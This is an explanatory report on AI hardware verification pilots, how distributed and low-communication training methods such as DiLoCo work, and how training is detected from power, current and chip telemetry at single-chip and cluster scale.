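# Distributed and low-communication training: what AI verification pilots on a single cluster can and cannot show

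## What verification pilots test, and the question distributed training raises

AI verification means checking from outside whether a company or state follows rules about how it builds and runs AI systems. Much of the field focuses on hardware, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips for months, and an inspector can count the chips and measure the power they draw and the data they send. Researchers have begun testing these methods on real equipment in verification pilots, which are limited trials run before anyone relies on a method. Each of the 2026 pilots runs in one place, on a single chip, one or two servers, or a rack, but training can be spread across many places. This raises the question of what detecting training in one cluster shows about a run spread over twenty sites.

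### What an agreement might limit, and who checks

What verifiers must measure depends on what an agreement restricts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules on models, data and code. Such a rule might cap the number of operations used to train a model, or require a model to pass tests for dangerous abilities before wide release. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, gives some narrower claims that could need proof: that certain chips run finished models and do no training, that the model they serve has passed certain evaluations, or that a training run follows agreed code and data.

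The operator is the party that runs the chips, and the verifier is the party that checks them. Some of the literature calls the operator the "prover". In verification between rival states, each side would probably play both roles.

The verifier cannot take the operator's word because each side gains by cheating while the other holds back. Harack, Trager and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma in *Verification for International AI Governance*. In that dilemma, two parties fail to cooperate, even though both would be better off if they did, because neither can count on the other. Companies face a similar problem. In July 2026, leading figures at the major AI developers wrote a letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. Fortune (2026), reporting on the letter, gave the reason that no single company can credibly slow down alone.

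Verification is also technically difficult because the operator controls the building, the software and the logs, so reports from its own machines are weak evidence if it is determined to cheat. Yet the operator has legitimate secrets, such as the model itself and its customers' data, and will not show a rival's inspectors everything. Most proposals therefore have the verifier measure something from outside, or check a narrow claim without seeing the material behind it. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) argues that without such tools, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres and sending inspectors, and that the tools would let the data centres restart.

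Baker and colleagues say a verifier must confirm both that declared uses of computing power are what the operator says they are and that no undeclared uses exist. Undeclared uses could run on spare capacity in known data centres, in hidden data centres, or on "large, decentralized collections of AI chips". A pilot inside one cooperating facility can test a good deal of the work of checking declared uses, but much less of the search for undeclared ones.

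### One step of training

A neural network is mainly a very long list of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Usually, several copies of the model process different data in parallel, and one training step goes as follows.

Each copy takes a batch of data, say some thousands of passages of text, and predicts the next word or word-piece (a token) at every position. This is the forward pass. The copy then works backwards through the network to find how a small change in each weight would have altered its error. The result of this backward pass is the gradient, which has one number for every weight. The copies saw different data, so their gradients differ. They exchange them over the network and take the average, and each copy then makes the same update:

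new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here N is the number of copies, g₁ to g_N are their gradients, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. (Real systems process the average further before applying it, but this doesn't change the pattern of communication.) The copies are now identical again, and the next step begins. The exchange that makes them identical is called synchronisation.

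The exchange moves a lot of data. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per number, one gradient is two terabytes, and ordinary training repeats the exchange at every step, often every few seconds, for months. A large model also does not fit on one chip, so each "copy" is a group of chips that pass data among themselves within the step. Operators have therefore traditionally put the chips for a training run at one site and joined them with a very fast network, an arrangement called a co-located cluster.

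Inference is the use of a finished model to answer requests. It needs only the forward pass, with fixed weights and no gradients, and one copy of the model can answer a user without communicating with the others. Its inputs and outputs are mostly text, at a few bytes per token. Training should therefore have a different pattern of computation and communication, which a verifier can look for. A detection signature is a measurable pattern of this kind in power, current, chip telemetry or network traffic.

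The line between training and inference has blurred somewhat, because much of a reinforcement learning run consists of inference. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of building a model, the model produces many answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely.

### Counting the computation

The unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, a floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. For a standard language model the total is easy to estimate. In the forward pass each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much. Training therefore takes roughly

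6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens)

and inference about a third of that for each token. A model with 70 billion weights reaches 10^24 FLOP after some 2.4 trillion tokens.

A compute threshold turns such a count into a rule. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines it as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible, and notes that an agreement can state it as a total, in FLOP, or as a processing speed, in FLOP per second. The table below lists the most relevant thresholds. Two come from laws in force, and the lowest comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in 2025. The last column assumes that an NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre chip, sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of its peak.

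| Rule | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Training above this level is banned | about 290 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties | about 2,900 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | The model counts as a frontier model, and its developer takes on duties | about 29,000 |

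Neither law forbids training, and both leave developers to count their own compute. The draft treaty would need a verifier, and would also require operators to register clusters at least as large as 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so the rule covers clusters far smaller than a forbidden run would need at a single site. The rule makes sense only if small clusters matter, either because they can be expanded or because they can be used together.

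### The pilots that exist

Amodo Design is building a pilot on one rack of NVIDIA H200s, chips that compute as fast as the H100 and have more memory. The pilot tests recomputation, in which a second machine reruns a sample of the rack's recorded work to check whether the results match. Devices on the cables, called network taps, record the data that enters and leaves the rack. The results seldom match exactly even when the operator is honest, because chips may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next and round them differently. The pilot uses a method from *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) to separate this harmless noise from tampering. The method compares the tokens the operator's model produced with the predictions of a trusted reference copy.

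A good match supports the claim that the declared model generated the declared text, but it provides only indirect evidence about training. If declared inference accounts for all the traffic and all the chips' working time, little of either is left for training or anything else.

Memory wipes support the same accounting. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes early tests on a tray of H200s. The verifier makes the operator fill the memory with data that only a long calculation can produce, then asks for the contents of random locations and allows too little time to recompute them. From these tests, Amodo estimated that wiping one tray of the newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without disks and about a day with them. The whole system has to be wiped at once, and the estimate assumed that a question and its answer take one millisecond. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres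 in that time, so the round trip limits the verifier's machine to roughly 100 kilometres from the memory it checks. Twenty sites that exchange data would need a verifier's machine near each one, and all of them would have to be wiped at the same time. The single-tray test doesn't show whether that is practical.

Amodo also supplied the equipment for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which used current sensors on an H200 NVL, the plug-in card version of the chip. The recordings cover training, inference and work unrelated to AI, and some capture training during periods the operator had declared as inference. Of all this work, the paper comes closest to a direct test for training, but only at the scale of an individual chip.

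The other main builder is the startup Lucid Computing. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute, using two servers with eight H100s each. The project tests whether a verifier can establish where the chips are, what kind of job they are running and which model they have loaded, while the institute continues its ordinary work on them. The institute also runs the red team, which tries to defeat the system. The red team writes its test plan without showing it to Lucid, and the results are published whatever the outcome. This independence is the project's main strength because, by Lucid's account, adversarial testing is among the least developed parts of the field and nobody has yet red-teamed recomputation.

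One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computation from power readings with an error of no more than 10%. An error of that size equals the work of fewer than two chips in a sixteen-chip cluster, but in a cluster of a hundred thousand it equals the work of ten thousand, enough by the arithmetic above to pass 10^25 FLOP within 100 days. An error that is acceptable in a pilot could therefore be too large for a treaty. Lucid writes that "Sixteen GPUs is not a frontier cluster" and calls the step from two servers to a hundred thousand chips unsolved. It adds that the system can verify nothing about chips that nobody declared or fitted with its devices.

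Lucid Computing also offers researchers free use of a cabinet in a commercial data centre in Sunnyvale, California. Lucid's *Lab Access Program* describes the cabinet as suitable for trying out instruments and audit procedures, but not for measuring the signatures of cluster-scale work, because it has no fast training network and no guaranteed AI chips.

Researchers outside these two firms have also produced prototypes and plans. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, mentions a recomputation prototype from Roy Rinberg of Harvard and early measurements of chips' power signatures. It also reports that the research organisation RAND was hiring people to build prototypes. The meeting focused mostly on inference, and the account lists proving claims about training, such as how much computation a run used, as a direction for future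 research. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, proposes a design for checks between rival states.

None of these projects spans more than one site, and there seems to be no public account of a multi-site pilot that checks workloads. The closest system at scale is NVIDIA's location-tracking tool. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that the tool covers 100,000 chips and that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates its accuracy at about 20 miles at best. Such a tool can help show that chips are where their owner said they would be, but not what they are computing or whether chips in one country are working on the same model as chips in another. It also doesn't help with chips that have gone missing. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026)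 cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

### From one site to twenty

There is a reasonable case for small trials. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that, at a workshop of about forty people, demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts looked viable and could come close to representing what a treaty would need. This is plausible for components, because a network tap that loses data on one rack will lose data on a thousand, and a current sensor that cannot distinguish training from inference on one H200 is unlikely to do better on another.

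The layout of a training run changes what a verifier is measuring. Suppose twenty equal sites share a run of 10^26 FLOP. Each performs 5 × 10^24, half the EU figure, although the law's threshold applies to the model, and so to the total across all sites. A verifier who measures one site perfectly still has to learn that the other nineteen belong to the same run. Methods such as DiLoCo may also reduce the heavy exchange of gradients, because they let groups of chips train separately for many steps and merge their changes only occasionally. A verifier who recognises training by its constant synchronisation may then be looking for a pattern that has become rare.

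How much this matters depends on whether such training works well enough for anyone to choose it. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many data centres with minimal loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification must then cover small data centres as well as large ones. They made this assumption deliberately pessimistic so that their proposals would still work if it came true. Even so, they expect rules on data-centre computation, which they judge unverifiable today, to become verifiable after about five years of serious effort.

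## Distributed, low-communication and decentralised training

People may call a training run "distributed" because its chips sit at several sites, because the chips seldom exchange data, or because many different people own them. These properties often occur together, but a run can have any one without the others. For a verifier, the location of the chips determines how many places there are to inspect, the frequency of synchronisation affects how much traffic passes between those places, and ownership determines whom to ask for access.

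### Location, synchronisation and ownership

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) aim to clarify the terminology for policymakers. Engineers used to call any training run on more than one chip "distributed", but that description now fits every leading model. Kryś and colleagues propose reserving "distributed training" for runs that a central body coordinates across physically distant pools of chips. They use "decentralised training" for runs that have no central coordinator and rely on pools contributed by a community.

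They place runs on a grid by the number of contributing parties and the number of locations. xAI's Grok 3 had one party and one location. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had one party and many locations. INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters (weights) that the startup Prime Intellect trained with contributors on several continents, had many of both. The remaining square, for many parties in one location, contains only a question mark.

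The grid has no axis for synchronisation. Kryś and colleagues reasonably treat low-communication methods as a technique that serves both kinds of training, so a verifier cannot infer from either of their terms how much traffic to expect.

If one company averages gradients at every step across two data centres 50 kilometres apart, its training is distributed but not low-communication. A signal makes the round trip in about half a millisecond, which is negligible compared with a step of several seconds, and with enough fibre between them the two sites can work much like one. Kryś and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that the largest cloud companies could do this over much longer distances by using the spare optical cable that already crosses the United States. They list GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained in more than one data centre, but they give no synchronisation schedule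 for either and the distances are not public, so neither model can serve as an example of low-communication training.

In the reverse case, an operator divides the chips in one building into eight islands and runs DiLoCo across them. One reason is that a failure in one island need not stop the others. The chips have a single owner and an inspector would find them all at one address, but the islands would not constantly exchange gradients.

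Volunteers who train a model over the internet combine all three properties. Their links are slow, so they have little choice but to communicate rarely. INTELLECT-1, for example, synchronised once every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues define decentralised training by the absence of a central coordinator, but write that no protocol is fully decentralised yet, because some server or organisation still merges the updates or assigns the work. Ownership is easier to check, so training counts as decentralised here when many independent owners contribute the hardware. A company that rents chips from three cloud providers and runs them itself is doing distributed but not decentralised training, even though three firms own the machines. If volunteers trained without any coordinator, a regulator would have no single point of control to act on, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)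 lists among the challenges of decentralised training.

| Case | Sites | Exchange between groups of chips | Who owns the chips | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run in one hall | One | Every step | One company | Co-located |
| Two nearby data centres | Two | Every step | One company | Distributed |
| DiLoCo in one building | One | Every few hundred steps | One company | Co-located, low-communication |
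| DiLoCo between distant data centres | Several | Every few hundred steps | One company | Distributed, low-communication |
| INTELLECT-1 | Many | Every 38 minutes | Many contributors | Decentralised, low-communication |

### Why synchronise less often

On a slow link, chips that synchronise at every step spend most of their time waiting. Suppose that an island computes for c seconds per step, that an exchange takes s seconds, and that the chips are idle while it lasts. If the islands synchronise once every H steps, the share of time they spend computing is

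H × c / (H × c + s)

Kryś and colleagues give an example of training over the public internet in which each step takes 4 seconds of computation (c = 4) and each synchronisation takes 60 seconds (s = 60). If the islands synchronise at every step, their chips are busy 6.25% of the time. If they synchronise every 500 steps (H = 500), the chips are busy 97% of the time and the islands exchange data about every 33 minutes.

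Copies of a model drift apart when they train separately on different data, and averaging two good networks does not always produce a good one. Much of the research on low-communication training concerns how to let the copies train separately for a long time and still merge them well.

The simplest method is local SGD. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves every weight a little against its gradient. In local SGD, each worker does this on its own, and the workers average their weights only occasionally. Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that local SGD makes as much progress per gradient as ordinary training on convex problems, where the error surface is shaped like a single bowl. Over T steps, it can reduce the number of exchanges by a factor of up to √T, or a thousand for a million steps. The proof doesn't extend to language models because a neural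 network's error surface has many valleys.

Researchers in federated learning had the same idea, but their aim was to learn from data on many phones or other devices, where privacy or bandwidth made it impossible to collect the data in one place. In federated averaging, each device trains for a while on its own data, and a server then averages the results. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces DiLoCo back to this work, and points out that if every device takes exactly one step between averages, with batches of equal size, the method is the same as ordinary training. Ordinary and low-communication training therefore differ only in degree, and an operator can choose how many steps to take between averages.

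### DiLoCo step by step

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind adapted federated averaging to language models in *DiLoCo*, which is short for Distributed Low-Communication. With M islands, round t of training goes as follows.

1. Every island starts from the same shared weights, θ(t−1).
2. Island i trains alone on its own share of the data for H steps, called inner steps, and ends with weights θᵢ(t). It uses AdamW, the usual update rule for language models, which adjusts the step for each weight according to that weight's past gradients.
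3. The island subtracts its new weights from the old ones: Δᵢ(t) = θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t).
4. The islands exchange these differences and take the average: Δ(t) = (Δ₁(t) + … + Δ_M(t)) / M.
5. An outer update treats the average as if it were a gradient and applies it to the shared weights. Every island then copies the result, θ(t), and the next round begins.

If the outer update simply subtracts Δ(t), the new weights are the plain average of the islands' weights, as in federated averaging. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the earlier movement forward. In its usual form this is

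v(t) = μ × v(t−1) + Δ(t)

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − η × (Δ(t) + μ × v(t))

where v is the accumulated movement, η is the size of the outer step and μ is the share of past movement that carries over. The authors settled on η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9.

Suppose two islands start with a single weight at 1.00, and after H steps one has moved it to 0.80 and the other to 0.90. The differences are 0.20 and 0.10, which average 0.15, so plain averaging would set the weight to 0.85. In the first round v(0) is zero, so v(1) is 0.15, and the outer update subtracts 0.7 × (0.15 + 0.9 × 0.15), or about 0.20. This sets the weight to 0.80, so the outer update moves it further than plain averaging would, in the same direction that both islands moved it.

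Only step 4 requires communication between islands. Within an island, the chips still exchange data at every inner step, so each island needs its own fast network. DiLoCo reduces the number of chips that must be in one place by a factor of about M, but it still requires clusters.

The main experiment trained a 150-million-parameter model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then on eight islands for 64,000 more with H = 500. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better). Ordinary training with the same amount of computation and the same number of steps reached 15.30, while communicating 500 times as often. A third run used the same computation for eight times as many small, sequential steps. It reached 14.72, better than both, but took eight times as long. DiLoCo therefore gave up some efficiency per FLOP in return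 for speed, as the paper acknowledges.

The method tolerated long gaps between exchanges. Perplexity was only 2.9% higher with H = 1,000 than with H = 50. Dropping half of the islands' updates at random raised perplexity by 2.1%. Adding islands beyond eight brought little further benefit. The largest model had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the leading models of the time.

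Later results have been more mixed. *OpenDiLoCo*, an open-source replication that trained a model across two continents and four countries, found that DiLoCo was effective in some settings but wasted computation in shorter runs, and concluded that it is not always a substitute for ordinary training. *AutoLoCo* (2026) tests DiLoCo on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, the model trained using DiLoCo with eight workers scored more than four points lower than the one trained the ordinary way.

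### Streaming DiLoCo

Plain DiLoCo lowers the total traffic between islands but not the peak. After the H steps, every island sends its whole set of differences at once, and all of them wait until the exchange ends. An operator would have to either pay for a fast link that sits idle nearly all the time or accept a long pause in every round.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes. First, they divided the model into parts of several layers each and synchronised the parts in turn. With H = 100 and two parts, for example, the islands exchange the first part at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each part still goes 100 steps between exchanges, but no exchange involves the whole model. In a 24-layer model with three layers to a part, the peak amount of data per exchange falls by a factor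 of eight.

The islands also stopped waiting. They continue training while a part is in transit, and fold in the merged version a few steps later. By then each island has changed its own copy of that part, so it can blend the two:

new weights = α × local weights + (1 − α) × merged weights

An island discards the training it did during the delay if α = 0, and ignores the other islands if α = 1. Quality hardly changed with delays of up to ten steps, but the authors recommend no more than five because longer delays save little extra time.

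The third change was compression. The islands send each difference as a 4-bit number, which can take only 16 values, but do the arithmetic at full precision.

With all three changes and H = 100, a one-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens reached the same error as an ordinary run (2.45) while exchanging 400 times fewer bits. Synchronising a hundredth as often and sending 4 bits instead of 16 would together account for the 400-fold reduction. The low-communication model did slightly better on two of three question-answering tests and about two points worse on the third. The main experiments used two islands, and the largest model had four billion parameters.

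The changes seem to depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested the overlap alone, without dividing the model into parts, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a five-step delay. Training broke down after about 900 steps with H = 100, and after about 500 with H = 30. Sending the model in parts may therefore keep training stable, as well as lowering the peak.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

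In both earlier versions the islands train in step, so if one slows down or loses a chip, the others eventually have to wait for it. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google DeepMind, April 2026) describes a version in which no island waits for any other.

A central program called the syncer holds the shared weights. It runs on ordinary processors and does little computation. Each island trains continuously and tells the syncer after every step how many steps and tokens it has completed since it last received each part of the model. When a part is due for merging, the syncer waits only until a minimum number of islands have reported, which in most of the experiments was one. It then allows a short grace period for others to join, collects the part from every island that has reported, and computes a weighted average:

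Δ = (w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …), where w = tokens × (tokens / steps)

An island that has processed more data since the last merge counts for more in the average. For most of the model, the syncer averages the lengths and directions of the islands' differences separately, because the differences point in nearly unrelated directions and plain averaging would shrink the result as the number of islands grew. The syncer then applies the outer update and sends the merged part back, and each island replaces its own version when the new one arrives. An island that was absent resumes with slightly old weights and catches up over the following exchanges.

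The team tested the grace period by training a two-billion-parameter model on two generations of Google's chips, with added artificial differences in speed. With no waiting, the model averaged 51.4% on text tests and 25.7% on image tests. The grace period raised these scores to 55.3% and 37.0%, about as good as when every island waited for all the others.

The model is divided into 24 parts of similar size, and each part merges once every 24 steps (H = 24), so at every step one part leaves each island and another arrives. The link between sites therefore carries light, steady traffic, whereas plain DiLoCo would produce rare bursts. The description "synchronises rarely" applies to any given weight but not to the connection.

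The table compares Decoupled DiLoCo on eight islands with ordinary training when no hardware fails. The scores are average percentages over seven text tests and seven image tests.

| Model | Training tokens | Text: ordinary | Text: Decoupled | Images: ordinary | Images: Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
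| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 68.4 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

The Decoupled DiLoCo team conclude that their method matches ordinary training. That is fair for text, where the differences are under one point and go both ways. On images, the method scored lower at all three model sizes in the shorter runs, by up to 2.1 points, but the gap closed when the 5-billion-parameter model was trained on a trillion tokens. Doubling the number of islands to 16 lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's image score by four points. The team also cite Acker and colleagues, whose variant of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training. Any loss at these sizes looks too small to deter an operator with a good reason to distribute a training run.

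These runs are small, however. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per weight per token, the trillion-token run took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, and the run used around 3% of that. There are larger low-communication runs, including Covenant-72B, which contributors trained over the internet.

The team tested resilience by simulating failures on clusters far larger than the one they had. They assumed that each chip fails about once a year, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure roughly every 26 seconds. Goodput, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training, was 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight islands and 58% for ordinary training that can drop failed chips and carry on. Google DeepMind's public summary of the work (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*) gives 27% for ordinary training, but that figure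 is for a system that cannot drop failed chips, so 58% is the fairer comparison. The advantage doesn't depend on distance, so operators have a reason to use the method inside a single building too.

The team also ran one experiment across distant sites, training a 12-billion-parameter model on eight islands in four regions of the United States. According to Douillard, the links between them carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, within reach of existing connections between data centres. The islands worked at about the same speed as when they shared a data centre. Ordinary training over the same links was more than ten to twenty times slower, though the team call this comparison "somewhat contrived" because anyone planning such a run would arrange more bandwidth in advance. They give step times for this run but no quality scores, so it shows that the communication works over long distances, but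 the evidence on quality comes from the smaller models.

### How much data passes between sites

For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, each site sends about 200 gigabytes (GB) in one full exchange. If a training step takes ten seconds, the average traffic depends on the interval between exchanges as follows.

| Exchange | Time between exchanges | Average traffic | In gigabits per second | Total in a day |
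|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 10 seconds | 20 GB/s | 160 | about 1,700 terabytes |
| Every 100 steps | about 17 minutes | 0.2 GB/s | 1.6 | about 17 terabytes |
| Every 500 steps | about 83 minutes | 0.04 GB/s | 0.32 | about 3.5 terabytes |

The first row requires a very large dedicated connection. The other two fit within the 2 to 5 gigabits per second that linked the American sites in the Decoupled DiLoCo experiment. Sending 4-bit numbers would reduce every figure by another factor of four.

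Average data rates don't show the peaks. With plain DiLoCo and H = 100, the link is idle for nearly 17 minutes and then must carry 200 GB. Sending this within the time of one step requires 20 GB/s, the same rate as in ordinary training. If the operator divides the model into 24 equal parts and sends them in turn, each part is about 8.3 GB and can be sent within one step at 0.83 GB/s.

Published simulations give results of the same order. For a 100-billion-parameter model, Streaming DiLoCo (Douillard et al.) estimated that ordinary training needs about 300 gigabits per second between sites to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while its own method needs between 1 and 5. Ordinary training needs more than its average data rate because the chips sit idle until each exchange finishes. Decoupled DiLoCo simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres with one-second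 steps, and found that ordinary training needs 198 gigabits per second and its own method 0.84. Without compression, its method needs 3.3, so sending each number in fewer bits cuts the requirement by a factor of about four, and the rest of the method cuts it by a factor of 60.

The worked example omits several factors that would change the traffic a verifier measured on a real cable. It counts one copy of the data leaving each site. In a ring, a common arrangement in which each site passes partial sums to the next, each of N sites sends 2 × (N − 1) / N times that amount, which is 1 times for two sites and 1.75 times for eight. *AutoLoCo* notes that traffic on the physical links also depends on the software and the method of combining updates, so counting the model's bytes gives only a first estimate.

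The example also counts only the updates. Training data, saved copies of the model and status messages may share the same cable, and traffic within each island is far heavier than traffic between islands. An island that joins late or returns after a long failure needs the current weights and the two numbers AdamW keeps for each weight. In this example, that is at least 600 GB, three times the size of a normal exchange.

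## How detection signatures arise and where they have been tested

A chip draws a lot of power when it multiplies large matrices, because most of its circuits are switching, and much less when it waits for data. Training includes stages that inference lacks, so it leaves its own patterns in the power draw. Some of these patterns arise inside every chip that trains, while others arise only when many chips compute and communicate in time with each other. A pattern's cause determines where a verifier must put the sensor and whether a result from one chip should also hold for a large cluster.

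### Signatures from inside a chip

Unlike inference, a training step includes a backward pass and then an optimiser update, in which the chip applies the gradients to the weights.

Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference because of the backward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this as a physical limit on how well training can be disguised, because an operator who drops the backward pass is no longer training the model. That is right, but a power meter doesn't show how many tokens a chip has processed, and a chip that runs inference on three times as many tokens per second does about as much arithmetic as one that is training.

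Rahman and Tajdari found a similar overlap in arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. They tested 286 non-training workloads on an H100, and 101 fell within the range typical of training. A detector therefore has to measure how a chip's activity changes over time as well as its average level.

The optimiser update is easier to recognise. For every weight, the chip fetches the weight, its gradient and the two numbers that AdamW keeps, does a few sums and writes the results back. Its arithmetic units spend most of this time waiting for memory, so the chip draws less current. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current drawn by one H200 and found that this update made training stand out more than anything else. It shows up as a short, deep dip, and they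 measure its depth as

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current) / (median current)

The forward and backward passes draw a fairly steady current, so the depth is near zero when there is no update. An update that cuts the current to a third of its usual level has a depth of about 0.67.

These are per-chip signatures. A sensor on a single chip can pick them up, whatever the other chips are doing.

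### Signatures from chips acting together

In ordinary training, the power draw of the whole cluster rises and falls as the copies of the model alternate between computing and exchanging gradients. According to *EasyRider* (2026), the power draw of a large cluster may fall by 80–95% within a fraction of a second at the end of each step, which comes every few seconds. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model a milder cycle, in which power drops by about 30% and computation takes up 55–80% of the time.

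The drop in power is smaller when the software lets a chip send the gradients of one layer while it computes those of another. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre with 83,000 GB200 chips and attributes the power swings to communication that does not overlap with computation in this way. The paper also reports that the power peaks of different chips and racks differ by milliseconds, which is negligible in a cycle of about a second.

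This rhythm arises when chips wait for one another, so it almost disappears when a chip works alone. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) report in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that the training cycle changed the power draw of a single A100, an older data-centre chip, by only about 0.4%.

The rhythm stands out in a large cluster because of the way the swings add up. Suppose that each of N chips swings by a watts. If they swing together, the total swing is N × a. If each swings at its own random moment, most of the swings cancel and the total is only about √N × a. With 10,000 chips and a swing of 100 watts each, the totals are 1 megawatt and 10 kilowatts. A meter on the whole building therefore picks up what the chips do in unison much better than what each does separately. (Gradient exchange also leaves a collective signature in network traffic.)

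Measurements from the power grid confirm that the rhythm exists at full scale. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from grid sensors at a 100-megawatt AI training site served by the US utility Dominion Energy. Most of the regular variation was slower than one cycle per second (1 hertz, or Hz), with components at 0.4 Hz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds, and 0.8 Hz. A component at twice the main rate is normal for a pulse that isn't a smooth wave. The pattern could change completely every few days, as the operator changed the work. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that the 0.4 Hz cycle was at first mistaken for a grid stability fault.

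The engineers at Dominion already knew that the site trained AI models, and they weren't trying to distinguish training from inference. Their data show that a meter outside the site can pick up the collective signature, but not how often a detector would be right.

### Detecting training from a chip's own readings

NVIDIA chips continuously report figures such as their power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these figures once a second in 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop part to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. They used machines with at most eight chips each and trained models with up to 70 billion parameters.

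A random forest, a classifier in which several hundred decision trees vote, correctly classified 98.2% of 30-second windows from runs it had not seen after being trained on the readings. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the windows in which no training took place. The data included 421 runs of disguised training, so the accuracy figure also covers attempts to hide training.

The classifier transferred well to new chips when it was trained on a variety of chip models. It was at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth model after training on the other eight. A classifier trained on a single consumer card did much worse, and its accuracy was often below 50% on data-centre chips.

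Rahman and Tajdari also tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, and retrained the classifier after each round. They then left one family at a time out of the training examples, to imitate an operator with a new idea. Average accuracy on the unseen family was 95.2%, or 92.2% if the average includes attackers who had studied the classifier's internals. Detection was weakest against those attackers, at 43–87%. (Gargiulo and Kulp cite the 98.2% as the result for unseen disguises, but it is the accuracy over the whole collection.)

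On machines with several chips, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of the unseen disguises. Rahman and Tajdari say this is partly because it learned to recognise the data passing between chips during training. But none of their nine readings measures the fast links between chips, so the classifier can only have picked up indirect effects, such as changes in power. They expect training to remain distinctive in larger clusters because it needs so much communication, but they didn't test training across more than one machine.

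The method also depends on genuine, current readings. The operator's own software reports them and could replace them with invented or old ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that special hardware protects the readings and the channel that carries them to the verifier.

### Detecting training from supply current

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided relying on the operator's software by clamping a sensor around the chip's power cables. They recorded 930 ordinary traces, each five seconds long, at about 10 million readings per second. The traces cover inference and three kinds of training for 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, as well as 25 types of work unrelated to AI. A random forest classified the traces as training, inference or other work with 97% accuracy on language models it had not been trained on.

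A slower sensor may be enough. Nearly all the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256. Slower sensors would be cheaper to fit to many chips, although a verifier would still need physical access to each chip.

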